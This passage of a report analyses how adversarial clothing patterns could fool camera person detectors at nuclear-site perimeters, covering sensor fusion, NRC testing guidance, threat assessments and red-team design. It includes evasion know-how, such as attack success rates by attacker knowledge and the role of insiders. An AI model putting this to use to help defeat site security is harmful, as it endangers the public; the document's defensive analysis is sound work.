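Disagreement between a visible and a thermal camera is another warning sign, but it also occurs without an attack. With the miss rates from the earlier coat example, the two detectors would disagree on 77% of people wearing the coat. If each detector independently misses 5% of people in ordinary clothes, they would disagree on 9.5% of those people. A site could reduce these false warnings by requiring the disagreement to last for several frames. But the check fails if both detectors miss the person, as they usually did with the patch that Wei, Huang and colleagues designed for both sensors.

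### What a buyer can ask for

Buyers should first ask for an adaptive test by someone other than the vendor. The tester needs full access to the detector and the defence, and should try several attack methods. When Zhang and colleagues tested their masking without adversarial training, one adaptive attack left AP at 71.7 and another lowered it to 58.8. A vendor that reported only the first result would have made the defence look much stronger. The tester should also show that the attack works, for example by checking that it defeats the same detector with the defence switched off.

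The crossing tests described earlier should include patterns that cover the whole body, worn by people of different builds, because a defence's results against a square patch on the chest are weak evidence of how it will perform against patterned clothing.

A defence can also make a detector worse when nobody is attacking it. In the October 2025 study's simulations, the undefended detector had an AP of 88.5 when people wore clothes with a random pattern. Adding SAC lowered this to 48.5, presumably because SAC masked the clothes as if they were a patch. Jedi lowered the AP of Zhang and colleagues' hardened YOLOv8 from 66.3 to 49.3 on ordinary photographs. Buyers should therefore ask how many people the system misses with the defence on and off, in both ordinary and brightly patterned clothes. They should also ask for the number of nuisance alarms per camera per day, measured on their own site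 over several weeks and in different weather.

The vendor should measure speed with all cameras running on the hardware it will supply. Zhang and colleagues' defence raised the processing time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. At five pictures a second from each camera, that would reduce the number of cameras one processor can handle from eight to three. If the vendor compensates by analysing fewer pictures, the system has fewer chances to detect someone.

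The contract should also require the vendor to repeat these tests after every change to the detector, defence or confidence threshold. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* shows how an update can bring back an old weakness. The researchers repeatedly computed new patches against a YOLOv10 model and retrained it to resist them. When they trained each version on only the three newest patches, it did worse against the previous patches than the version before it. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data prevented this, but new patches still lowered the accuracy of every hardened version. A vendor should therefore keep every pattern that has defeated its product and test each update against all of them and against new patterns designed for that update.

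## What else would have to fail at a nuclear site?

An intruder who evades the camera software at a nuclear site has got past only one part of its protection. The other perimeter sensors would also have to miss the intruder, or an operator would have to dismiss a real alarm. The intruder would then have to get through the remaining barriers before armed guards arrived. These other layers help less in arrangements where the camera software can suppress the other sensors' alarms when it fails to detect an intruder.

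NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide for licensed sites, divides physical protection into detection, delay and response. Sensors and operators detect an intruder, barriers such as fences and locked doors delay them, and guards respond. In a proposal for new security rules, NRC (2026) lists the tasks as detecting, assessing, interdicting and neutralising a threat. Interdicting means getting guards into position in time to stop the intruder, and neutralising means that they do stop the intruder.

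Barriers help the guards only after someone has noticed the intruder. Suppose an intruder needs eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the equipment they want to damage, an operator needs one minute to confirm an alarm, and guards need another five to arrive. An alarm at the fence leaves two minutes to spare. If the first alarm instead comes from a building door five minutes into the intrusion, the guards arrive three minutes too late, however reliable the door sensor is.

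A camera that watches the ground just inside the fence can therefore matter even if a later sensor would certainly catch the intruder. Suppose the fence sensors catch 90% of intruders, and the camera catches half of the rest in time for a response. Together they give a timely alarm for 95% of intruders. If adversarial clothing reduces the camera's catch to 5% of those the fence sensors miss, the figure falls to 90.5%, and the share of intruders who get through without a timely alarm nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%.

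### When an alarm counts as a detection

A sensor alarm tells an operator that something has happened, but the cause might be a deer. Until someone knows that a person is there, the site has little basis for sending armed guards. Many security engineers therefore count an intruder as detected only when a sensor has raised an alarm and someone has correctly assessed it:

P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(correct assessment)

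If a sensor responds to 95% of intruders and operators correctly assess 90% of those alarms, the site detects 85.5% of intruders. If frequent nuisance alarms lead operators to dismiss more alarms, so that they correctly assess only 60% of the real ones, the site detects 57% of intruders, even though the sensor works as well as before.

The Department of Energy (DOE) and the NRC use the word "detection" differently. According to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), a Sandia National Laboratories presentation about a sensor system described below, DOE uses it for sensing and assessment together, while the NRC uses it for what DOE calls sensing and treats assessment separately. A detection rate of 90% in an NRC document therefore does not account for the operator's mistakes in assessment.

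Operators can make many such mistakes because real intrusions are so rare. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets a design goal of no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. (The NRC calls an alarm false if nobody can identify its cause.) It also says a zone should generally be no longer than 100 metres. A square site with 400-metre sides would have 16 zones and could meet the goal with 32 unnecessary alarms a day, or one every 45 minutes. An operator might assess thousands of these alarms without seeing an intruder.

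Adversarial clothing should have little effect on the assessment step if a person performs it, because the pattern does not hide its wearer from someone who is already looking. Horowitz describes two methods that the 1997 guide accepts for commercial nuclear plants, and both rely on a person. Fixed cameras can show the operator what set off the alarm and the moments just before it, or guards at fixed posts can look for themselves.

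### Cameras that sense, assess or filter

The same camera in an alarm system can be used to detect intruders or to assess alarms. The manual by Bowen and colleagues covers video motion detection with other intrusion sensors and has a separate chapter on video assessment. When a camera is used for assessment, another sensor raises the alarm, and the camera shows the operator what is there. Assessment needs no neural network, so there is no person detector to fool. When the camera is used as a sensor, its software has to raise the alarm.

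Software can also decide which alarms from other sensors an operator sees. Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues propose this in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* to relieve overloaded operators. When a sensor raises an alarm, software analyses the video leading up to it. If the software classifies the cause as harmless with high confidence, the system logs the alarm but does not show it to the operator. An alarm confidently classified as an intrusion goes straight to the operator. When confidence is lower, the operator gets a warning with the software's best guess at the cause.

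| Use of the camera | What raises the alarm | If the software misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The camera's software | Other sensors can still raise the alarm |
| Assessment by an operator | Another sensor | The operator still sees the video |
| Automatic filter | Another sensor | The system may hide a real alarm |

Galiardi and colleagues tested their approach on the i-LIDS sterile-zone footage described earlier. Their best algorithm correctly sorted 93.1% of short clips into "person" or "background". That figure is hard to interpret for security because it combines false alarms, which waste an operator's time, with missed people, which could hide an intrusion. The team plotted the two error rates separately and found that which algorithm missed fewer people depended on how they sampled the video. They did not test the software on anyone trying to evade it.

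### Either sensor, or both?

The difference between adding a camera as a sensor and using it as a filter is easy to calculate. Suppose a perimeter has a camera with a person detector and one other sensor. Each detects 90% of intruders, and their misses are independent. Adversarial clothing cuts the camera's detection rate to 10% but doesn't affect the other sensor.

| Intruder | Camera | Other sensor | Alarm if either senses them | Alarm only if both sense them |
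|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial clothes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

As with paired thermal and visible cameras, the result depends heavily on how the system combines the two sensors. If either can raise the alarm, the system detects 91% of intruders in adversarial clothes (1 − 0.9 × 0.1), slightly more than the 90% the other sensor would detect on its own. If both must detect the intruder, the system catches only 9% (0.1 × 0.9), a tenth of what it would catch without the camera.

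A filter that hides every alarm in which it finds no person follows the stricter rule, whatever the vendor calls it. Camera software therefore carries much more risk when it filters other sensors' alarms than when it serves as an extra sensor. The design by Galiardi and colleagues is safer than the simplest filter because uncertain alarms still reach the operator. If adversarial clothing made their software wrongly dismiss half of the alarms with high confidence and mark the rest as uncertain, the operator would see 45% of intruders instead of 9%, which is still half of what the other sensor would have reported unfiltered.

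Sites have a good reason to require two sensors to trigger together before alerting an operator. Suppose each sensor produces 20 nuisance alarms a day at random times. An operator who sees every alarm has about 40 a day to assess. If the system shows only alarms that both sensors produce in the same ten-second slot, the operator sees a nuisance alarm about once every three weeks. Real nuisance alarms are less random, since a deer can set off both sensors, but the reduction could still be very large. A site that drops this rule needs another way to keep its operators attentive.

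One compromise is to let the software change the order of alarms but never hide one. Another is to hide an alarm only when the software identifies a harmless cause, such as a fox, and to treat "no person found" as a reason to look. This second option helps only if the software rarely mistakes an intruder for an animal, so the site would have to test that too. An operator who reviews the hidden alarms the next morning may discover that the filter is faulty, but too late to stop an intruder.

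Before letting a filter hide alarms, a site could run it silently for several months. Operators would still see every alarm while the software recorded which ones it would have hidden. During that time, staff would run the crossing tests described earlier, including those with unusual postures, and count how many real alarms the filter would have hidden.

### What 90% detection at 95% confidence proves

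The usual test standard for a perimeter sensor is a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence. This means that a sensor with a true detection rate of only 90% would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. According to Horowitz, NRC guidance describes a programme in which a system meets the standard by detecting 30 out of 30 test intrusions. A sensor with a true rate of 90% would have a 4.2% chance of doing that (0.9^30).

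Detecting 49 out of 50 also meets the standard, but 48 does not. Horowitz describes another option that the guidance allows, in which a site runs one performance test a week and needs no further testing if at least 50 of the year's 52 tests succeed. By the same calculation, this option is slightly too lenient.

| Result needed to pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
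|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 4.2% | 74% |
| At least 49 of 50 | 3.4% | 91% |
| At least 50 of 52 | 9.7% | 98% |
| At least 48 of 50 | 11.2% | 99% |

As the last column shows, even a sensor that detects 99% of intruders would fail a test requiring 30 detections out of 30 about a quarter of the time. Under the guidance, sites should check for malfunctions after such a failure. Repeating the test until the sensor passed would undermine the standard, because a sensor that detects only 90% of intruders would have a 12% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

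These probabilities apply only to intrusions like those in the test. If 50 volunteers in ordinary clothes walk across a zone and the camera detects 49 of them, the result doesn't show whether it would detect someone in adversarial clothing. Including one such person among the 50 barely helps, because the camera could miss that person, detect the other 49 and still pass.

A larger random sample of clothes would not solve the problem, because a deliberate evader does not choose clothes at random. If a camera detected 98% of people overall but never detected anyone wearing one particular pattern, it would easily pass a test on a random sample of visitors, but an intruder who knew about the pattern could wear it to avoid detection.

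NRC guidance already applies this reasoning to other kinds of evasion. The 1997 guide presumes that adversaries are determined and knowledgeable, and sets the goal of detecting anyone who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether they run, walk, crawl, jump or roll through the perimeter. Horowitz adds that performance tests should use the most vulnerable part of each zone and the approach most likely to succeed there. The design goal lists movements but no clothing, probably because the sensors the guide covers do not detect people by what they wear. Under the same principle, tests of a camera with a person detector should include clothing patterns. Each pattern, like each posture, would need enough trials of its own, and the site still would not know how the detector performs on untested patterns.

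### NRC guidance in late 2026

The NRC's main guidance on perimeter alarms, Regulatory Guide 5.44, is older than all the detectors discussed so far. NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, a status list updated on 8 September 2026, still lists the October 1997 third revision as the latest. The NRC reviewed the guide in 2010 and took no action, reviewed it again in 2015, and decided in 2020 to revise it. The draft fourth revision followed in February 2023, but in April 2026 Horowitz still described that revision as forthcoming.

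The guide describes methods the NRC's staff consider acceptable. Sites do not have to follow it, but a site that uses another method has to justify it. The draft has sections on microwave, electric-field, buried-cable, infrared, taut-wire and fibre-optic systems, but none on video analytics. A camera with a person detector would probably count as one of the "other intrusion detection systems". According to Horowitz, the draft says the NRC will consider such a system only after the site and a qualified independent organisation, such as a national laboratory, have tested its performance.

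The regulations behind the guide may change before the guide does. In June 2026, the NRC proposed replacing many detailed security requirements for power reactors with general performance criteria. The proposal would drop the requirements for a fixed lighting level, a minimum of ten armed responders, and isolation zones, the clear strips beside a perimeter barrier that make intruders easier to see. Sites would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise threats up to the design basis threat, the official description of the adversary they must be able to defeat.

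The NRC argues that modern detection and assessment technology has greatly reduced or eliminated the need for clear strips, and that it can outperform a human observer under the old lighting level. This may well be true of ordinary intrusions. But a site that used the new flexibility to replace clear ground and lighting with camera analytics would depend more on software that an intruder might deliberately fool. Plants that comply with the present rules would not have to change.

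Under the proposal, a plant could also rely partly or, with the NRC's prior approval, entirely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects that other duties could delay local police, who also lack the training and resources to defend against modern terrorist threats. A slower response makes early detection more important. In the earlier example, if responders needed ten minutes instead of five, even an immediate alarm at the fence would come too late unless the site added barriers.

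Some future reactors might need much less of this protection. The proposal would exempt a site from most of the physical protection rule if its operator could show that no attack within the design basis threat could cause a release above the NRC's dose limits, even with no detection or armed response. At such a site, camera evasion would matter much less for preventing sabotage.

The security proposal had apparently not become final by late October 2026, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. The fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 5.44 is not among the draft guides issued with the proposal, so finishing the security rule would not by itself update the advice on testing perimeter alarms.

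### Detecting people by how they move

Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) combines several sensors and looks for movement that seems purposeful. Horowitz lists radar, laser scanners, sonar, passive radio receivers and video among the sensors it can use. A branch in the wind keeps returning to the same place, while someone heading for a building produces detections that advance across the ground. DMA groups detections that may belong together and keeps several possible explanations until later detections favour one.

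*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports two sets of tests with people. (SMRs are small modular reactors.) In the first, testers walked slowly, ran, crawled on hands and knees, and crawled on their bellies across ground beyond a fence. DMA sensed all 35 attempts of each kind, which shows with 95% confidence that the true sensing rate for each is at least 92%. These figures don't include assessment by operators. At a sensing rate of 92%, operators would have to assess about 98% of real alarms correctly for the site to detect 90% of intruders, as DOE defines detection.

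The second set imitated the perimeter of a small reactor site and included 576 tests, with people crossing straight, diagonally and at corners. Russell reports that the results of both sets exceeded DOE's requirements for perimeters. The evidence on nuisance alarms is weaker, because Sandia recorded them for only 28 hours in the tests beyond the fence. Even if none had occurred in that time, the true average could be as high as 2.6 a day, at 95% confidence. The 1997 guide recommends recording them for a year at each site.

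Russell's drone results are more useful for understanding fusion because they compare single sensors with combined ones. Sandia flew drones 95 times and tested three radars, both alone and together with a passive radio receiver. The receiver alone detected 25% of flights and caused no nuisance alarms.

| Sensor | Flights detected, radar alone | Flights detected, fused | Nuisance alarms per day, radar alone | Nuisance alarms per day, fused |
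|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| Radar B | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| Radar C | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

Russell reports that detection improved by 10% to 83%, but these are relative figures. The largest is a rise from 23% to 42%, or 19 percentage points. The fused detection rates are almost exactly what one would expect if an alarm from either sensor were enough and the sensors' misses were independent, which would give 42%, 66% and 85%. But an ordinary either-sensor rule would also have kept all of the radar's nuisance alarms, whereas DMA removed at least 94% of them. In these tests, DMA combined the high detection rate of an either-sensor rule with the low nuisance rate of a rule that requires both sensors to alarm.

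According to Russell, DMA does this by deciding when to accept an alarm from any one sensor and when to require agreement between sensors. An intruder in adversarial clothing would also have to defeat a radar, which can still follow them as they move across the ground. The 1997 guide also argues for combining any two different kinds of sensor, because an intruder would have to defeat both at the same time.

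The advantage of a second sensor disappears if the fusion software dismisses its alarms whenever the camera detects no one. If the fusion rule is written by hand, engineers can read it to check whether both sensors have to agree. Evans (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications to and Implications for Nuclear Security*, contrasts such rules with fusion in which software learns the relationships between sensors from data. A learned system might treat "no person in the video" as strong evidence of a nuisance alarm, because in its training data that was nearly always true. Nobody would have written that rule, and the system could still pass every test with people who weren't trying to evade detection.

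A site can check whether its alarm depends on a single sensor without making any adversarial clothing. Testers could replace the person detector's output with "nothing found" while volunteers cross the perimeter, then see whether the fused system still raises the alarm. They could repeat the test for each of the other sensors. If the system raises no alarm when one sensor reports nothing, it depends on that sensor, however many others it has. Unplugging the camera would not be an adequate test, because a broken camera is different from a working one that reports no person.

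In Sandia's regulatory work, Horowitz concludes that a commercial plant could use DMA for both detection and alarm assessment if it obtained several exemptions or approved alternatives and passed performance tests. If software alone did both jobs, the same deception might lower both factors in the detection formula. Keeping an operator who looks at the video would preserve a check that adversarial clothing hardly affects.

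Some of the exemptions concern the perimeter's layout. Russell estimates that a DMA perimeter would cost 40% less than a traditional one, partly because it needs no separate zones, cable trenches or lights for detection, although guards may still need lights. Under the rules in force in April 2026, a plant that removed its isolation zone would need an exemption, but the NRC's June proposal would end that requirement. Horowitz expects the lack of 100-metre zones to affect whether the NRC accepts DMA, because ground, sun and wind vary around a real site and the NRC would probably want tests of each part.

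Sandia planned to finish a vulnerability assessment of DMA in June 2026 and to have a commercial version by September 2028. The tests Russell describes varied how people moved, and a buyer should ask whether the assessment also varied what they wore.

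## Could an intruder rehearse evasion, and should threat assessments assume it?

A vulnerability assessment that varies what intruders wear must also make an assumption about what they know. An intruder could rehearse evasion on a detector similar to the site's, but could not reproduce the site itself elsewhere. This leaves uncertainty that makes an adversarial pattern risky to rely on, although an insider could help remove much of that uncertainty. Threat assessments should therefore include detector evasion wherever camera software can raise or suppress an alarm.

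### How much does knowing the model help?

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can compare patterns by their scores but cannot directly calculate how to improve them. This attacker is in a weaker position than one with white-box access, but a stronger position than one who knows only the general type of detector and relies on transfer.

Lapid and colleagues tested all three situations in one digital study. Besides the white-box attacks described earlier, they made patches using only each detector's output scores, then tried each patch on the other four detectors. The table shows the detectors' average precision (AP) for people, so a lower number means a more effective patch. The white-box column gives the result of the more effective of two attacks.

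| Detector | No patch | Exact model known | Only outputs known | Patch from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 23.2 | 31.4 to 48.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 11.3 | 16.3 | 44.1 to 57.7 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 25.6 | 28.6 | 36.0 to 46.3 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 41.6 to 59.3 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 85.9 | 57.3 | 76.7 to 80.2 |

Attacks on the first four detectors were weaker when the attacker knew less, but seeing only the outputs was often nearly as good as having the model. L-DETR was an exception, probably because the two white-box attacks, run with their default settings, suited this transformer badly. This exception shows little about the value of knowledge, because an attacker who has the model can also see its outputs and so cannot really be at a disadvantage.

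Part of each drop in AP comes from the patch covering the person. Patches from a simple random search were hardly optimised, yet they lowered Tiny-YOLOv3's AP by about 20 points, to 79.6. The last column may also understate transfer, because its patches came from the output-only method, and an attacker with a complete copy of another model could use a white-box method on that copy.

The output-only results are weak evidence of what someone standing outside a fence could do. The method used 110,000 queries per attack and needed the detector's confidence scores, which Lapid and colleagues acknowledge an attacker may not have. If each query required a person to walk past a camera, at one walk a minute, one attack would take 76 days without a break. A security system also normally shows its scores only to the people who run it.

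Even an attacker who had the exact detector model could not be confident of crossing undetected. Zhou and colleagues designed garments to evade a particular detector, yet it still found the wearer in most of their real video clips. An attacker who knew only the general type of detector would not know whether an attack developed on another model would transfer almost completely or hardly at all, since published results include both.

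### What a rehearsal leaves out

Suppose an intruder tries a garment ten times in front of a similar camera and the software misses them every time. At 95% confidence, the true success rate is above 74%, but only for that camera, software and setting. More rehearsals would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't show whether conditions at the site resemble those in the rehearsal.

The site may have retrained the detector on its own footage or chosen a different confidence threshold. The threshold alone can make a large difference, as it did for Liang and colleagues' patches. The site's cameras may also be higher or have different lenses, and the light may change between the rehearsal and the attempt.

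A rehearsal with one camera also leaves out the other sensors and the guards. Suppose an intruder gives a pattern a 60% chance of working on the site's version of the detector and, if it does, a 70% chance of still working with the site's cameras and lighting. The chance of evading the camera software is then 42%. If another sensor, which the rehearsal did not test, independently misses only 10% of intruders, that sensor is the largest obstacle, and the chance of evading both is about 4%.

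An outsider also gets almost no feedback from the site, because alarms normally appear on a screen in a control room. If nobody reacts to a person near the fence, the detector may have missed them, or an operator may have checked the video and decided no response was needed.

When guards react visibly to few alarms, an observer learns little from seeing no reaction. Suppose the observer thinks a pattern has an even chance of working, and guards react visibly to 30% of alarms at that spot. Seeing no reaction should raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to 59% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7)). If guards reacted visibly to every alarm, seeing no reaction would prove that the pattern had worked. Assessing alarms on camera before sending anyone therefore has a small security benefit beyond saving the guards' time, as long as it doesn't delay the response to a real intrusion.

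### What would make an intruder more certain

An insider could give an intruder much of the missing information, including whether an alarm had sounded. This is the best argument against relying on an intruder's uncertainty, because a site that is safe only as long as outsiders don't know its settings may stop being safe if an employee or contractor reveals them.

The protection is also weaker when many customers run the same software with the vendor's default settings, because the results of a rehearsal on one installation are more likely to apply to the others. Public base models have a similar effect, since a vendor's retrained version may keep some of the original's weaknesses. Rehearsing on either still wouldn't show an intruder where a site has put its cameras or what other sensors it uses.

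Eggers and Sample (2020), in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, considered such attacks for a US nuclear security programme. They wrote that evasion attacks often require knowledge of the model, and that leaked information can help attackers develop them. They considered attacks on AI systems possible but much less likely than simpler attacks, and expected attacks on AI systems to become more frequent over the following three to ten years (late 2023 to late 2030). They gave no probabilities and found no studies ranking the risk, so their assessment is an informed judgement that later events can hardly disprove.

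### What the design basis threat says

The US design basis threat has a public part and a secret part. The public text, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, covers sabotage and the theft of nuclear material that could be used in weapons. It describes adversaries who may attack violently, by stealth or by deception, in one group or several. They are well trained and willing to die, and they know enough to identify the equipment or locations they need. They may have weapons, explosives, vehicles and inside help. It also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs and cyber attack, but does not mention camera software or clothing.

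More specific details, such as particular weapons, are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which only cleared people with a need to know may read. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC rule behind much of the present wording, says the agency can revise these documents without changing the regulation if the revisions stay within the regulation's public wording. The phrase "attack by stealth" seems broad enough to include a patterned coat, so the NRC could already have added detector evasion without the public knowing.

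The NRC has reviewed the threat periodically since 1979, together with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. According to the 2007 rule, its staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have been "observed in use, discussed, or trained for". Other agencies comment on these, and the staff can ask the Commission to add a tactic that could significantly affect security. The NRC aims to define a threat that a private security force can reasonably defend against. It does not try to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks someone could imagine.

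Insiders have long been part of this threat. The public text distinguishes passive insiders, who provide information, from active ones, who might disable alarms or join the attack. In 2007, the NRC removed the word "individual" from the provision to allow for more than one insider.

Other countries write their own threat statements, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* counts people with authorised access to either the facility or sensitive information as possible insiders. A vendor's engineer who knows a site's camera settings could therefore be an insider without having visited the site. The guide also recommends considering collusion between insiders and outsiders.

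The IAEA lists computer-related tools and knowledge of software vulnerabilities among an adversary's possible capabilities, which fits detector evasion fairly well. But a pattern printed on clothing corrupts the data a detector receives without touching the site's network, so isolating the network does not stop it. The physical and computer security teams may each regard it as the other's problem, so a site should make one person responsible for it.

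### Should it include detector evasion?

No intruder seems to be publicly known to have used a computed pattern to evade a person detector. The known uses are research tests, public demonstrations and protest clothing. The lack of known intrusions is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful evasion might leave no alarm to investigate and guarded sites rarely publish details of their failures.

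The lack of a known case is still the best reason to leave evasion out of a threat statement. Taken strictly, the NRC's criterion concerns what potential adversaries do, discuss or practise, and the people who discuss adversarial clothing in public are mostly researchers, artists and privacy campaigners. A threat statement that included every technique shown at a conference would soon become useless. One could also argue that evasion needs no separate entry because the threat statement already includes attack by stealth.

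The skill required is a weaker reason to exclude evasion from a threat assessment. Designing a pattern that works on an unknown detector, on moving cloth and at a distance is still difficult. But the design basis threat already includes well-trained people with knowledge of the site, and years of published research have made evasion easier to attempt.

Even an adversary who is willing to die may care whether the attack succeeds, and would have good reason not to rely on a pattern that might not work. But someone might wear one as an extra precaution in a plan that does not depend on it, even if its chance of working were low. The risk is that a strange pattern could attract a guard's attention.

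The strongest argument for including evasion in threat assessments compares the cost of preparing with the cost of failure. If testing a site's detector against adversarial patterns cost $50,000 a year and a successful sabotage would cost $10 billion, the tests would pay for themselves by lowering the annual probability of sabotage by one in 200,000. But nobody can measure probabilities that small, and the same calculation could justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable attack. The argument also needs some evidence that the precaution addresses a real weakness.

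A site can get that evidence from its own vulnerability assessment. Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, give the standard measure of a protection system's effectiveness:

P_E = P_I × P_N

P_I is the probability that the site detects the adversary early enough for guards to interrupt the attack, and P_N is the probability that the guards then defeat the adversary. Analysts calculate P_E for scenarios they derive from the design basis threat, so if that threat omits a technique, the scenarios may omit it too.

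Detector evasion lowers P_I much more at some sites than at others. Suppose P_N is 0.9 and every detection comes in time. With the two sensors in the earlier example, adversarial clothing lowers P_I from 0.99 to 0.91 if either sensor can raise the alarm, so P_E falls from 0.89 to 0.82. If both sensors have to agree, P_I falls from 0.81 to 0.09 and P_E from 0.73 to 0.08. Detector evasion is therefore a modest concern where either sensor can raise the alarm, but it would be reckless to ignore it where both must agree.

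Whether a threat assessment should include evasion therefore depends mainly on what the camera software does. If the software can suppress alarms, or if no other sensor would give a timely warning, the assessment should assume an intruder who knows the type of detector and tries to evade it. A private security force can readily defend against such an intruder, since the main precautions are testing and sensible alarm rules. The assessment need not assume such an intruder where operators use cameras only to check alarms from other sensors.

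The threat statement needs only a general sentence about evading automated detection through appearance or behaviour. Specific patterns belong in test guidance, which authorities can update more easily. A regulator that is unsure can use the IAEA's provision for new and emerging threats. Under this provision, authorities and operators act at once, separately from the existing design basis threat if necessary, and revise the design basis threat later.

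### Keeping the configuration confidential

The IAEA recommends protecting a design basis threat as sensitive information when sites use it to design their security. A site should protect its detector's configuration the same way, including the model's name and version, the confidence threshold, the alarm rules and any filters. Test results need at least as much care, because a list of the patterns and postures the system missed would help an intruder more than the model's name.

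Eggers and Sample advise organisations to check which sensitive facts about them are public, remove or protect what they can, and recognise that adversaries may already have the rest. Sites should also restrict access to raw confidence scores and log who runs the detector on anything other than its normal camera feeds, so that an insider or contractor testing many patterns is easier to notice.

Confidentiality should not be the main defence. Installers, maintenance staff and the vendor all need to know something about the configuration, and keeping a public base model's name secret does not remove its weaknesses. Too much secrecy also does harm if it keeps operators from learning the detector's limits or an independent tester from examining it properly.

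### Making the detector less predictable

Retraining a detector on a site's own footage should make an intruder's rehearsals elsewhere less informative, though how much less is unknown. Tuning is not worthwhile if it makes the detector harder to predict but worse at finding people.

Some direct evidence supports running different models on overlapping cameras. The best output-only patch that Lapid and colleagues made against Tiny-YOLOv3 lowered that detector's AP to 23.2 but left L-DETR's at 77.7. An intruder who had rehearsed against only one of these detectors would know little about how the other would respond. An attacker who knew both models could optimise one pattern against them together, so the benefit depends partly on keeping the choice of models confidential.

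Sites can also save the low-confidence boxes that the detector's threshold discards. A single one means little, since shadows and bushes produce them too, but a series of low-confidence "person" boxes that moves steadily across the ground is much more suspicious.

Suppose each of 16 cameras discards 300 weak boxes a day, but only two series of boxes per camera last for a full second and move like a walking person. Staff would review 32 short clips a day instead of 4,800 boxes. The clips might show an attempted intrusion, a rehearsal at the site or simply a threshold that is too high. Next-day review cannot stop someone who has already entered, so the most persistent series should go to an operator immediately.

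This logging would miss patterns that push the score almost to zero, though the motion check described earlier could catch some of them. Neither method seems to have a published trial at a guarded site, so each site would have to measure how many extra clips its staff could handle.

### Red teams with different knowledge

A red team plays the adversary in a test. Byrum and colleagues describe red teams as one way to develop attack scenarios from the design basis threat, and emphasise continuous testing as threats change. To test camera software, a site could give separate teams different amounts of information. One team would know only the general type of detector, and another would have the exact model and settings, as if an insider had helped. A third could see the detector's scores but not the model itself.

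Comparing the teams would show how much the site depends on secrecy. Suppose the fully informed team crosses without an alarm from the camera software in 12 of 20 attempts, and the team that knows only the general type does so in 2 of 20. The site would then depend heavily on secrecy, and a leak would be serious. If the results were 12 and 11, keeping the configuration secret would add little, and the site should concentrate on improving the detector and its alarm rules.

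Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If two succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The tests should also use the site's own cameras, and the guards should know that an exercise is under way so that nobody mistakes a tester for a real intruder.

According to a guide from the UK's Nuclear Institute, a site should repeat its vulnerability assessment after a major modification or a change in the design basis threat. A site that uses camera software to raise or suppress alarms should treat an update to that software as a major modification, even though the cameras and fences stay the same, until tests show that detection has not become worse.

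US regulation may soon leave more of this timing to the sites. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would replace the security review required every 24 months with reviews timed according to risk. It would also cut tactical response drills from four a year to two, on the grounds that sites have mature training programmes. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

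Scheduling reviews by risk could suit camera software better than a fixed interval, since a vendor may release several versions in 24 months. But this helps only if the site counts a new detector version as a change in risk. Otherwise, the software could change several times before anyone checks whether an intruder can evade it.
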